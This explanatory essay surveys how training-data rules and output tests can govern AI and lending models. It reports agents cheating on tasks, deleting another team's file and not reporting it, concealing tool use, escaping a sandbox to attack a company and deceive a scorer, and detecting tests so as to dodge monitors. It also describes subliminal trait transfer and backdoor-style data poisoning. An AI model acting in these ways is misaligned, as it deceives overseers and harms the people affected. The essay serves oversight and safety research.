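1. They gave a language model a trait, for example by instructing it to love owls. This model was the teacher.
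2. They asked the teacher to continue sequences of numbers.
3. They discarded any answer that did not fit a strict format, which left nothing but numbers.
4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on those numbers.
5. They asked the student questions such as which animal was its favorite.

After training on numbers written by a teacher model, student models named the teacher's favorite animal or tree more than 60 percent of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). Students whose teacher had no favorite gave the same answer 12 percent of the time. Cloud and colleagues call the effect subliminal learning, and they also found it when the teacher wrote computer code instead of numbers.

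Harmful traits can spread the same way. A model is misaligned if it behaves in ways its developers did not intend, such as giving users dangerous advice. The researchers had a misaligned teacher write number sequences and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but its students still produced harmful answers. *Subliminal Learning* (2025) describes a version closer to industry practice, in which a misaligned teacher wrote out its reasoning on math problems. The researchers kept only correct solutions whose reasoning seemed harmless. The students still became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not.

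Better filtering would probably not have helped. Cloud and colleagues tried to detect the traits in the data by asking language models to classify it, giving a model examples in its prompt, and reading many examples themselves. None of these methods worked reliably.

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested in *Beyond Owls* whether the effect extends to traits more complex than a preference for owls, which a one-line instruction can produce. They trained a teacher to count letters in strings of words, then fine-tuned a student on its answers to 11,000 unrelated requests. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27 to 44 percent, and a variant that adjusted only some of the network's weights reached 60 percent. A student trained on the original model's answers to the same requests stayed at 27 percent.

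They also used a chess game that a model can win only by cheating, for example by overwriting the board. A teacher altered to cheat wrote number sequences, and its students tried to cheat in 58 percent of games. The original model tried in 11 percent, and students of control teachers in at most 7 percent. The cheating teacher's students learned from its probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each step, which contain more information than the numbers alone.

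Lecture notes from an MIT course interpret subliminal effects as amplifying tendencies a model already had, without adding new information. That fits the owls and letter counting, which the original model could already do to some extent. It fits less well with another of Dubiński and colleagues' tests, in which the teacher was trained to reproduce the outputs of a small neural network with random weights. No earlier training data could have contained those outputs. A student that learned from the teacher's probabilities on unrelated text accounted for 38 percent of the variation in the outputs, while a student that learned from the text alone accounted for none. The best linear formulas accounted for 27 percent.

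### Why unrelated data can carry a trait

Cloud and colleagues prove that if the teacher and student start with the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student toward the teacher. The argument is short when training penalizes squared errors. Let Δ_T be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. Let *J* be a table of how much each output in the training data changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by about *J*Δ_T, and one small step toward them changes the student's weights by

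$$\Delta_S=\eta\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta_T$$

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. Multiplying the two changes together compares their directions:

$$\Delta_T\cdot\Delta_S=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2$$

The student cannot move away from the teacher, whatever the training data are about, because that would require a negative product, and the product is a square. The student moves toward the teacher unless the trait has no effect on the outputs in the data, in which case the student does not move at all.

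A toy model has two weights, *a* and *b*, which both start at 0. The model's preference for owls equals *a*, and the numbers it writes depend on *a* + *b*. A developer creates the teacher by raising *a* to 1, which also raises *a* + *b* to 1. The student starts with both weights at 0 and is trained on the teacher's numbers until its own *a* + *b* is 1. Both weights affect the sum equally, so each rises to 0.5, and the student ends up with half the teacher's preference for owls. If the student had a different design, its numbers might depend on *b* and a third weight, *c*. The same training would then raise those two and leave its preference for owls at 0.

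The theorem covers a single small training step, whereas fine-tuning takes many, and it does not predict how much the student's behavior will change. It does explain why the change depends much more on a shared starting point than on the content of the data.

### How similar the two models must be

In the original experiments, numbers from a teacher based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano affected students based on the same model but not students based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier version. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) also found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo, another family of open models. A Qwen student chose dogs in 10 percent of its answers before training on numbers from an OLMo teacher that favored dogs, and in 5 percent afterward.

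Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found exceptions in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* by running thousands of trials on small models, mostly from the Pythia family. They counted a student as affected if it gave the teacher's favorite animal a higher probability than any control student did. The table shows the share of students affected and the median rise in that probability among them.

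| Teacher and student | Students affected | Median rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect therefore doesn't require a shared base model, but it was less common and usually much weaker without one. Many of the strongest transfers between different Pythia models came after training so long that the student's general language ability got worse.

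Sharing a base model matters much less when the student learns directly from the teacher's probabilities. In this increasingly common method, the student writes ordinary text, and the teacher supplies its own probability for every possible next token. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs with different base models. In 13 of the 30, the teacher had a larger effect than one built from the student's own base model.

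The researchers had screened the text for mentions of bears, but the teacher's probabilities still covered animal names. In a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position, removing animal names from those tokens sharply reduced the effect. An inspector who read only the text would have missed this source of the preference.

### Reading the data and recording how someone made it

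A rule about training data could require content inspection or a production record. Content inspection means examining the data themselves, for example to find forbidden words. A production record documents how the data were made: which model wrote them, how its developer had trained or instructed it, and how the results were selected or scored.

An inspector who read only the owl numbers would have approved them. A record of how they were produced would have shown that they came from a model instructed to love owls and that the student had the same base model, which is a clear reason to test the student for the preference. Subliminal learning is therefore evidence for requiring production records instead of relying on content inspection. Cloud and colleagues likewise write that safety evaluations may need to examine the origins of models and data.

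The record has to be detailed to be useful. An entry that reads "Text generated by GPT-4.1" would not have revealed the instruction about owls, and the EU's public summary requires little more than the names of such models. A record also cannot describe a trait nobody has noticed in the teacher. If someone discovers the trait later, the developer can look up which other models learned from that teacher and test them. Those tests should cover similar traits too, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often acquire traits related to the teacher's own.

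Knowing who wrote the training data does not always reveal everything that influenced a model. In reinforcement learning, a student model can write its own answers while a second model, the judge, scores them. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the student can pick up a judge's preference from the scores alone. The results varied widely across 48 experiments, and the researchers detected no transfer from judges built on a different model. A production record should still name the judge, since a list of who wrote the documents would omit it.

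Selecting which examples a model trains on can also give it a new trait. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) started with existing datasets of preferred and rejected answers. They kept the examples whose preferences best matched those of a model given a particular instruction, such as to adopt a persona. Models trained on the selected examples acquired the chosen behavior, even if their designs differed. In one case, they replied in a language that did not appear in the data. A record of who wrote each example would be accurate and look harmless unless it also described how the examples were selected.

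Content inspection could also improve. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, searched for the instruction that would make a model most likely to produce a given dataset. In theory, this is the instruction the teacher was actually given. The search identified the teacher's favorite animal in 18 of 20 runs, and for one dataset it recovered an instruction describing "a profound love for cats". When they instead had another language model read examples and propose instructions over many rounds, it never named the animal.

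This search requires the right model as well as the data, and it was less reliable when the researchers had given the teacher its trait by altering the teacher's internal activity. It also found traits in datasets that had not changed the student's behavior under standard training, so a positive result shows that someone can recover a trait from the data, but not that a particular model will acquire it.

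The frequencies of the numbers may offer another clue. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that had the same overall frequencies. The random numbers kept 40 to 92 percent of the effect in Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo models. An inspector might notice that some numbers were unusually common, but would still need to work out that training on them leads to a preference for dogs.

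### Narrow training with broad effects

An inspector can sometimes understand the data and still fail to predict how training on it will affect a model. Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. Nature Asia's *Misaligned LLMs may spread bad behaviour across tasks* (2026) reports that the resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time, whereas the original model rarely did.

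The fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers to about 20 percent of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0 percent for the original. For example, when the researchers asked for its philosophical thoughts, it suggested that AI should enslave humans. They call this emergent misalignment and found it in several models, including one from Alibaba. Other researchers have produced it with risky financial advice and with examples of cheating on tasks, according to *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026).

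A security scanner could have found the flaws in the code, so the data would not have looked clean to every inspector. But an inspector who found those flaws would have had little reason to expect that a model trained on the code would talk about enslaving people.

Harmless data can have equally surprising effects. Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025), in *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which the assistant, asked to name a bird species, gave a name used in the 19th century but not today. The model then often behaved as if it were living in that century. It said the United States had 38 states and cited the telegraph as a major recent invention. In another experiment, training a model to name only Israeli dishes made its answers to political questions more pro-Israel.

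Betley and colleagues explain the bird result in terms of probability. To take invented figures, suppose a modern assistant would give an archaic bird name 1 percent of the time and a 19th-century speaker would do so 50 percent of the time. The 19th-century speaker is then 50¹⁰, or about 10¹⁷, times as likely as the assistant to give ten archaic names in a row. Training therefore strongly favors the 19th-century persona.

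This does not explain the model's answer about the telegraph, because a model that was old-fashioned only about birds would fit the data just as well. Betley and colleagues speculate that the broader 19th-century persona is simpler for the model to adopt. The model's earlier training included many 19th-century speakers, but probably none who were old-fashioned only about birds.

A production record would correctly describe this dataset as a list of old bird names, and few people would expect such a list to affect what a model says about American states. Betley and colleagues have no general theory that predicts these effects, and they warn that someone could exploit the effects by assembling individually harmless examples. They did not test whether existing methods for detecting suspicious data would catch such a dataset. For now, a developer has to test the fine-tuned model to find out what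 it learned.

### Facts that a model can piece together

An inspector who removes every statement of a dangerous fact from training data may still leave clues to it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models can combine such clues. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances and directions between known cities and places identified only by labels such as "City 50337". One of the labeled places was Paris, but no document said so. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometers away, and they added small errors to the distances.

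Each distance places the unknown city somewhere on a circle around a known one. Two such circles usually cross at two points, and a third shows which point is right. After training, the researchers asked the model which country City 50337 was in or what people ate there, without showing it any of the distances. It answered correctly more often than a control comparison would predict, so it must have combined information from many documents during training.

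Other models in the study estimated how biased a coin was after training on individual flips, or stated a mathematical rule after training on single examples of its results. But they failed to learn some of the rules, and smaller models had particular trouble with complex patterns.

It is unclear how far this applies to dangerous knowledge. The model learned from about 5,000 examples for each hidden city, all of them relevant, and it already knew a lot about Paris. A filtered training set might contain only a few vague clues to a laboratory technique, with no familiar name to connect them to. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task where the researchers compared them, and current models are far more capable than either.

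### Removing knowledge before training

The best evidence for inspecting training data comes from experiments that removed a whole subject from it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch with and without documents on biology that might be relevant to weapons. They used relatively harmless knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

The researchers searched each document for a list of terms. Their stricter filter removed every document with two or more of them, about 8 percent of the main training data. A milder version sent suspicious documents from the final stage of training to a trained classifier, which approved about half of them. Running the classifier took less than 1 percent of the computation needed to train the model.

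The researchers then tested the models with multiple-choice questions. Always picking the longest answer would score 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. In a harder format where the model could not compare the options, the filtered models did about as well as chance. Filtering caused no noticeable loss on tests of unrelated knowledge and common sense.

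Filtering matters most for open models, because users can retrain them. O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the filtered knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models with safeguards added after training. Even fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid the added safeguards, but it did not restore the filtered knowledge.

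Filtering had removed what the models knew about the subject, but they could still use the information when someone supplied it. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers. The filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant summary.

A safeguard called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal activity on a forbidden subject, prevented the models from using the summaries. Combining it with filtering gave better protection than either method alone. But no model withstood an attack that used both retraining and information in the prompt.

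### Filtering parts of documents

Deleting whole documents discards useful text and can still miss short passages that a model learns from. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) note that GPT-2 learned basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. They therefore filtered individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

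A small classifier marked the medical tokens in the training data. In one version, the model could still read those tokens but did not learn to predict them. A stricter version also replaced each marked token with a blank.

One study measured how well each model predicted medical text, then calculated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to do equally well. For the largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, the stricter filtering was equivalent to cutting the computation by a factor of more than 7,000, compared with about 30 for removing whole documents. Both methods had a greater effect on larger models.

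The largest filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly weakened their knowledge of biology, which is closely related to medicine, but not of other subjects. Restoring the medical knowledge took an attacker about 13 times as much text with the stricter filter as with a leading method for removing knowledge after training.

Rathi and Radford found that strictly filtering medical material out of a model's training data can make it better at recognizing medical questions it should refuse, although a model that knows nothing about a subject might be expected to miss them. After the same refusal training, the strictly filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of other requests. Models trained without medical documents did worse, refusing many harmless requests as well.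 Rathi and Radford suggest that a model only has to tell familiar material from unfamiliar material to refuse correctly.

### When filtering works

Filtering succeeded in these studies because the researchers removed specialized knowledge that was hard to infer from the remaining data, and nobody supplied it later.

Filtering removes specialized knowledge more easily than it removes tendencies. Facts about a particular virus appear in a small share of documents, and a model is unlikely to guess them. Rudeness, or a willingness to help with harmful requests, does not depend on precise facts. O'Brien and colleagues point out that models trained without toxic text are sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained with it, and suspect that this difference between knowledge and tendencies explains why. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds that filtering seems to work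 better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviors. The owl experiments fit this pattern, since no filter could remove the preference from training data that contained only numbers and no mention of it.

Whether a model can infer the missing knowledge depends on the rest of its data, much as a lending model can infer a deleted trait only if its other inputs reveal it. Some facts are nearly impossible to infer. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that Talkie, a language model trained only on texts published before 1931, predicts that a second world war is unlikely and describes 2026 as a world of steamships and railroads. The principles behind a laboratory technique may be easier to infer from ordinary textbooks.

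The effect of scale is uncertain. Filtering worked better on the larger models that Rathi and Radford trained, but in Treutlein and colleagues' experiments the stronger model was better at combining clues. O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering on models with 6.9 billion weights and stopped training them well short of the best models of that size. Neither filtering study shows how much a leading model, with far better reasoning, could reconstruct from a filtered training set.

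A model can regain filtered-out knowledge through retraining, a search tool or a document in the prompt. Retraining requires suitable text, which may be expensive to collect. The project that produced the stand-in biology texts spent more than $200,000 on all its datasets and test questions, including those on other subjects. *DETER* (2026) notes that Rathi and Radford's filtering method is weaker if the developer introduces it partway through training.

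Search tools are a more immediate problem because many chatbots already have them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer who controls access to a model could put search to use by training the model without the sensitive biology and letting it consult a database of that material only when working for trusted users. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes another approach, which is to confine the sensitive knowledge to a small set of weights during training. The developer can then delete those weights from the public version and keep them in the version for approved researchers.

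## Testing outputs, and where those tests mislead

When nobody can predict a model's behavior from its inputs or training data, someone has to run it and examine the results. Unlike an input rule, an output test can measure harm directly. But the tester has to choose the cases, the measure and the standard for passing. If those choices are poor, a harmful model can pass, and the result may lead people to trust it.

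### A test for pricing rules

Gillis proposes testing lenders in three stages:

1. The lender chooses its inputs and algorithm, which together fix a pricing rule.
2. The regulator applies that rule to a set of borrowers and records the price each would pay.
3. The regulator decides whether the differences between groups amount to discrimination.

Regulators can run this test before the lender serves its first customer. Gillis suggests withholding the set of borrowers from the lender until the test, so that the lender can't prepare for it.

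A raw difference in price is rarely enough to judge a pricing rule, so Gillis asks two further questions. One is whether the rule gives similar borrowers the same price. To check this, the regulator lists the characteristics that may justify a difference, such as debt, and compares borrowers who match on them. In an invented example, two thirds of white borrowers and 40 percent of Black borrowers have low debts.

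| | White borrowers | Black borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rate with low debts | 6.0% | 6.2% |
| Interest rate with high debts | 9.0% | 9.2% |
| Average rate | 7.0% | 8.0% |

The raw gap is one percentage point. Debt accounts for 0.8 points of it, and the other 0.2 is a difference between people with the same level of debt. Only that remainder would count as evidence of discrimination.

The result depends heavily on which borrowers the regulator treats as similar. Suppose the remaining gap disappears when the regulator also matches borrowers on credit scores. The lender then passes only if a credit score is an acceptable reason for charging more, and Gillis warns that credit scores may themselves be a source of disadvantage. Regulators cannot settle this with data, because the question is how lenders ought to treat people. For example, the law forbids lenders to price by marital status,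 even if it predicts default.

Choosing these characteristics is like drawing up a list of approved variables, except that the lender may still use variables that are not on the list. It could add rent payment records, for instance, as long as they did not create a large gap between similar borrowers. The regulator can also change the characteristics and rerun the test.

Gillis also asks whether a new pricing rule widens or narrows gaps relative to a baseline. The CFPB took this approach with Upstart, an online lender, which compared its model with a hypothetical one that used traditional variables and no machine learning. In 2020 the bureau also required Upstart to report how accurate the model's predictions were for each group.

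Using the old model as a baseline keeps regulators from rejecting a new one for gaps that were already just as large. But if existing prices are unfair, an equally unfair new model can pass. Gillis therefore suggests raising the standard over time.

### Impact ratios and New York City's audits

An impact ratio is one group's pass rate divided by that of the most successful group. If 60 of 100 applicants from one group pass and 42 of 100 from another do, the ratio is

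$$\frac{42/100}{60/100}=0.70$$

Under the four-fifths rule of thumb from 1978 US guidelines on hiring, a ratio below 0.80 is a sign of possible discrimination but not proof, since the employer may have a good reason for the difference.

The ratio of pass rates is unstable for small groups. If 6 of 10 applicants from one group pass and 4 of 10 from another do, the ratio is 0.67, but one more pass in the second group raises it to 0.83. The ratio can also hide differences in rare failures. If 99 percent of one group and 96 percent of another pass, the ratio is 0.97, which is close to 1, although members of the second group fail four times as often.

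New York City built Local Law 144 around this measure. The law, which the city has enforced since July 2023, applies to employers that use automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotions. They must notify candidates, publish the tool's impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, and have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. The auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data.

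Few employers appear to publish audits. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet that description.

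Enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

### How lenders look for fairer models

Lenders have tested models for discrimination for much longer, mostly out of public view. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about how lenders do this testing. Every interviewee at a lender subject to fair-lending law described a team responsible for compliance. Interviewees said routine inspections by regulators motivated this work more than the threat of lawsuits did.

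The lenders generally start with an input rule. Some lenders sort variables into red, yellow and green lists and bar red variables from their models. The lenders reserve full tests of results for the models that affect customers most, such as those that approve or price loans. They usually estimate race from surnames and addresses. One engineer said that tests mostly cover race and sex, although the law protects other characteristics too.

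If a model shows a large gap, many lenders look for a less discriminatory alternative, a model that predicts about as well with a smaller gap. These can exist because different combinations of variables may predict default almost equally well but affect groups differently. Lenders most often search by removing one variable at a time and retraining the model, a method several interviewees considered outdated for complex models. A few lenders build thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest one that performs within 1 or 2 percent of the best performer.

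The search also depends on how much accuracy the lender will give up. One measure of accuracy, KS, is the share of defaulters a model flags minus the share of repayers it flags, at the cutoff where that difference is largest. A model that flags 70 percent of defaulters and 20 percent of repayers scores 0.50, and an alternative that flags 69 percent of defaulters and the same share of repayers scores 0.49.

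One interviewee had met modelers who would reject that alternative, but pointed out that lenders may let a model's performance decline by 2.5 or 5 percent before they retrain it. If a lender tolerates such a loss when the economy changes, it is hard to argue that a smaller loss is unacceptable when it would reduce discrimination.

Many lenders also keep data on race away from the people who build models, because they fear a disparate treatment claim. One engineer said colleagues had to change a model after it failed a test but were not allowed to see the results. Another lender lets its modelers use an automatic bias estimator but limits the number of runs, because 150 attempts might indirectly reveal customers' demographics.

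A lawyer at one lender said the company often skips statistical tests when a model uses only ordinary credit data. The lender is deciding from the inputs not to check the outputs, even though ordinary loan variables in the Boston data predicted race well.

Black and colleagues did not interview anyone from a smaller lender, and the people they did interview may have described their employers too favorably. The interviews took place before the CFPB ended the effects test for credit, so lenders may since have cut back on this work.

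### Comparing profits

Approval rates and default rates can both mislead an auditor. A group may have a low approval rate because more of its applicants are risky. Default rates among approved borrowers can differ between groups even when a lender estimates every risk correctly and applies the same cutoff to everyone. Suppose the lender accepts anyone whose risk of default is below 10 percent. If half the accepted borrowers in one group have a risk of 2 percent and half have a risk of 8 percent, the group's expected default rate is 5 percent. If the accepted borrowers in another group are split evenly between risks of 6 and 8 percent, that group's expected default rate is 7 percent.

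*A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination* compares the lender's returns instead. In a competitive market, a lender that prices risk correctly should expect about the same return from every borrower, because higher interest offsets the risk of default. If loans to one group earn more, the lender has probably overcharged that group for its risk.

The researchers applied the test to 79,251 three-year loans that an online platform funded in 2019. They measured profit by the internal rate of return, the annual interest rate at which the present value of a lender's later receipts equals the amount it lent. For example, a $1,000 loan that brings back $1,080 a year later earns 8 percent.

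| Borrowers | Annual return |
|---|---|
| White, Hispanic and Asian | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Black | 7.7% |
| Women | 9.1% |
| Men | 8.3% |

By this measure, the platform gave Black borrowers and men relatively favorable terms and overcharged women. Risk aversion does not explain these results. A risk-averse lender might accept lower returns from safer groups, but Black borrowers and men had higher default rates, and the platform was aiming for higher returns from them.

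The platform did not share its risk scores, so the researchers trained their own model on the same inputs, without race or gender. This model underestimated default risk for Black borrowers and overestimated it for women. Adding race and gender as inputs corrected both errors, but a lender that did this would break fair-lending law.

The test includes only people who received loans, so it can miss a lender that wrongly turns away many reliable applicants from one group but earns the usual return on those it accepts. The researchers also had to estimate race and gender from names and addresses, which makes the comparison less precise.

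### Measuring how often agents cheat

A general-purpose model has no single decision, such as a loan price, for a regulator to compare. Testers instead choose a kind of behavior and count how often it occurs.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The company ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which each model cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that the company repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared storage area. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

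Cheating rates ranged from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. An input rule could not have revealed this difference, because the models received the same tasks. The test can separate the best models from the worst, but its estimates are too imprecise to reliably rank models with similar scores. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, for example, cheated in 4.1 percent of runs, with a margin of error from 1.2 to 7.8 percent.

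A low rate of cheating is also weak evidence about other hazards. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest on another of Gray Swan's tests, which measures whether instructions hidden in a document or web page can take over an agent.

Testers must also define cheating, much as a regulator must decide which borrowers count as similar. In a small experiment, Hoang (2026, *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*) told OpenAI's Astra model that the task would evaluate its ability to play chess. The model used a chess program in all 20 attempts and never disclosed it. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" that asked the model to rely on its own thinking, the model didn't use the program in any of five attempts. The first result may reflect a misunderstanding of the rules, but the failure to disclose the program is still worrying.

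Evaluators can also miss cheating. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to review agents' reasoning and actions, and treats the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds because the model may miss some cases. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm the cases its software found, but this check does not find cases the software missed.

### When test conditions differ from real use

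A model that behaves well in a test can still behave badly in real use because the conditions are different. The résumé models showed bias only when the prompts included realistic details about an employer.

Working in a team can change an agent's behavior too. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94 percent of the time after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34 percent of agents cheated. In networks of 256 agents, those with a cheating neighbor cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the rest.

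A company that tested one agent at a time could therefore greatly underestimate how often a team would cheat. Vaid's experiments were also artificial, so the exact rates may not carry over to ordinary work. But a real incident in July 2026 gives reason to take group behavior seriously. Faisal reports that OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their closed environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

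A test may also include information that a model would not have in the situation the test is meant to imitate. NIST describes agents that used such information to solve tasks. Their scores overstate how well they would do in real use.

Very rare harms require very large tests. If a harm occurs at rate *r* in independent runs, the chance of seeing none in *n* runs is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 percent when *r* is approximately

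$$r\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a thousand runs produce no harm, the rate of harm could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, or 3,000 cases in a million uses. Repeating the same few scenarios doesn't solve this problem, because the harm may occur only in situations they don't cover.

### Tuning a model to the audit

A company that knows the test cases can train its model to do well on them, or show the auditor one model and use another. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them.

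Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, studied what they call manipulation-proof auditing. The auditor chooses questions so that any model that gives the same answers must have nearly the same gap between groups. If the company's original model is *h* and its replacement is *h′*, the requirement is

$$|\text{gap}(h')-\text{gap}(h)|\le\varepsilon$$

for every permitted *h′* that agrees with *h* on all the audited cases, where ε is a small tolerance. The company can then replace its model, but it can't change the gap by much without contradicting an answer it has already given.

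This is easy for a simple rule. Suppose a lender approves everyone whose income is above some cutoff between $0 and $102,400. An auditor can ask about an applicant in the middle of the range, discard the half that the answer rules out, and repeat. Ten questions narrow the cutoff to a range of $100. Moving the cutoff within that range changes decisions only for applicants whose incomes fall inside it, so unless there are many of them, the gap between groups is almost fixed.

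A neural network can be flexible enough to give the same answers to an auditor's questions, whether there are ten or 10,000, while treating everyone else differently. An auditor relying only on questions would then have to ask about almost the whole population to rule out manipulation. The flexibility that can make a list of forbidden inputs ineffective also makes the model harder to audit from its answers.

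The auditor can run a more reliable test by having the company record a cryptographic fingerprint of its model before the auditor draws test cases at random from a population the company has not seen. If inspectors later find the same fingerprint on the model serving customers, the company has not swapped the model. They must also check the surrounding software, since a filter or a different prompt could change the results without altering the model.

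### Models that recognize a test

Even a fixed model may behave differently when an input looks like a test. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that detected tests, but a language model can learn to detect them without anyone intending it, just as it learns other features of its inputs.

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, explains why training might reward a model for using such a feature. In the scenarios Baum studies, an agent earns reward for completing a mission and loses some when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. If breaking the rule adds *g* to the reward, the monitor catches violations with probability *p*, and the penalty is *c*, then training favors breaking the rule whenever

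$$g>p\,c$$

Suppose a violation gains 10 points and carries a 50-point penalty if caught. If the monitor catches 30 percent of violations, the expected penalty is 15 points, so obeying scores higher. If it catches only 10 percent, the expected penalty is 5 points, so violating scores higher. An agent that can tell the two situations apart gets the most reward by obeying in the first and violating in the second. A tester who examined only the closely monitored situation would find no violations.

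This argument about incentives does not show how often real models behave this way, but there is evidence that models can recognize tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish tests from real use. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* page, citing The Decoder, reports that OpenAI has more recently said newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers.

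A model that recognizes a test may behave better, behave the same way, or take more risks because it concludes that nobody can get hurt. Testers therefore need to know both whether a model recognizes the test and whether that changes what it does.

### Hidden tests, monitoring and access

Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. This prevents a model from memorizing the answers and makes it harder for a developer to tune a model to the test. But a model can still recognize an unfamiliar test if it looks artificial. Keeping the items private also doesn't help if they leave out the situations in which the model does harm.

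Repeated testing gradually weakens a test's secrecy. A developer that submits 100 versions of a model and sees every score can keep the one that happens to do best, without ever seeing a question. Testers can limit the number of attempts or use new cases for the final decision. They should also keep the cases used for that decision out of training because, as Baum warns, more training can teach an agent to evade its monitor.

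The tester's independence also matters. Faisal reports that Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. A company in that position may be reluctant to embarrass its customers, so outsiders have reason to want their own access to test results and methods.

Monitoring after release covers situations that testers did not imagine, and it gives the model no artificial test to recognize. But the harm has often already happened by the time monitoring detects it. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, lists 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, including 622 involving destructive actions and 121 that software rated as severe. Nobody has verified the incidents, and the collection does not show how many tasks agents completed without trouble, so we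 can't calculate a failure rate from it.

People also tend to report only the harms they notice. A deleted file is obvious, but a faked success may pass as real work, and an applicant who pays too much for a loan may never see what others paid. Monitoring for discrimination therefore requires comparing groups systematically, but lenders often lack the necessary data on protected characteristics.

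An inspector with access to a model's internal activity could look for a feature that tracks whether the model treats a situation as a test, suppress that feature, and run the test again. If the model then misbehaves more, its earlier good behavior depended partly on recognizing the test. Anthropic tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and found that misbehavior increased in some tests. If the model still behaves well, recognition may nonetheless have played a role, because other parts of the model may contain the same information, as with the features for race and sex.

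An inspector can use training records to see which violations the developer penalized and how reliably its monitor caught them, then design tests for situations in which breaking the rules would have increased the model's reward during training. The records also help the inspector check whether any test cases got into the training data.

Governments are starting to require more outside testing. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has given leading AI developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. It also describes three bills in Congress that would create a federal testing program and let the government block dangerous models. How much this testing can find will depend partly on whether auditors can access the models' weights and training records.
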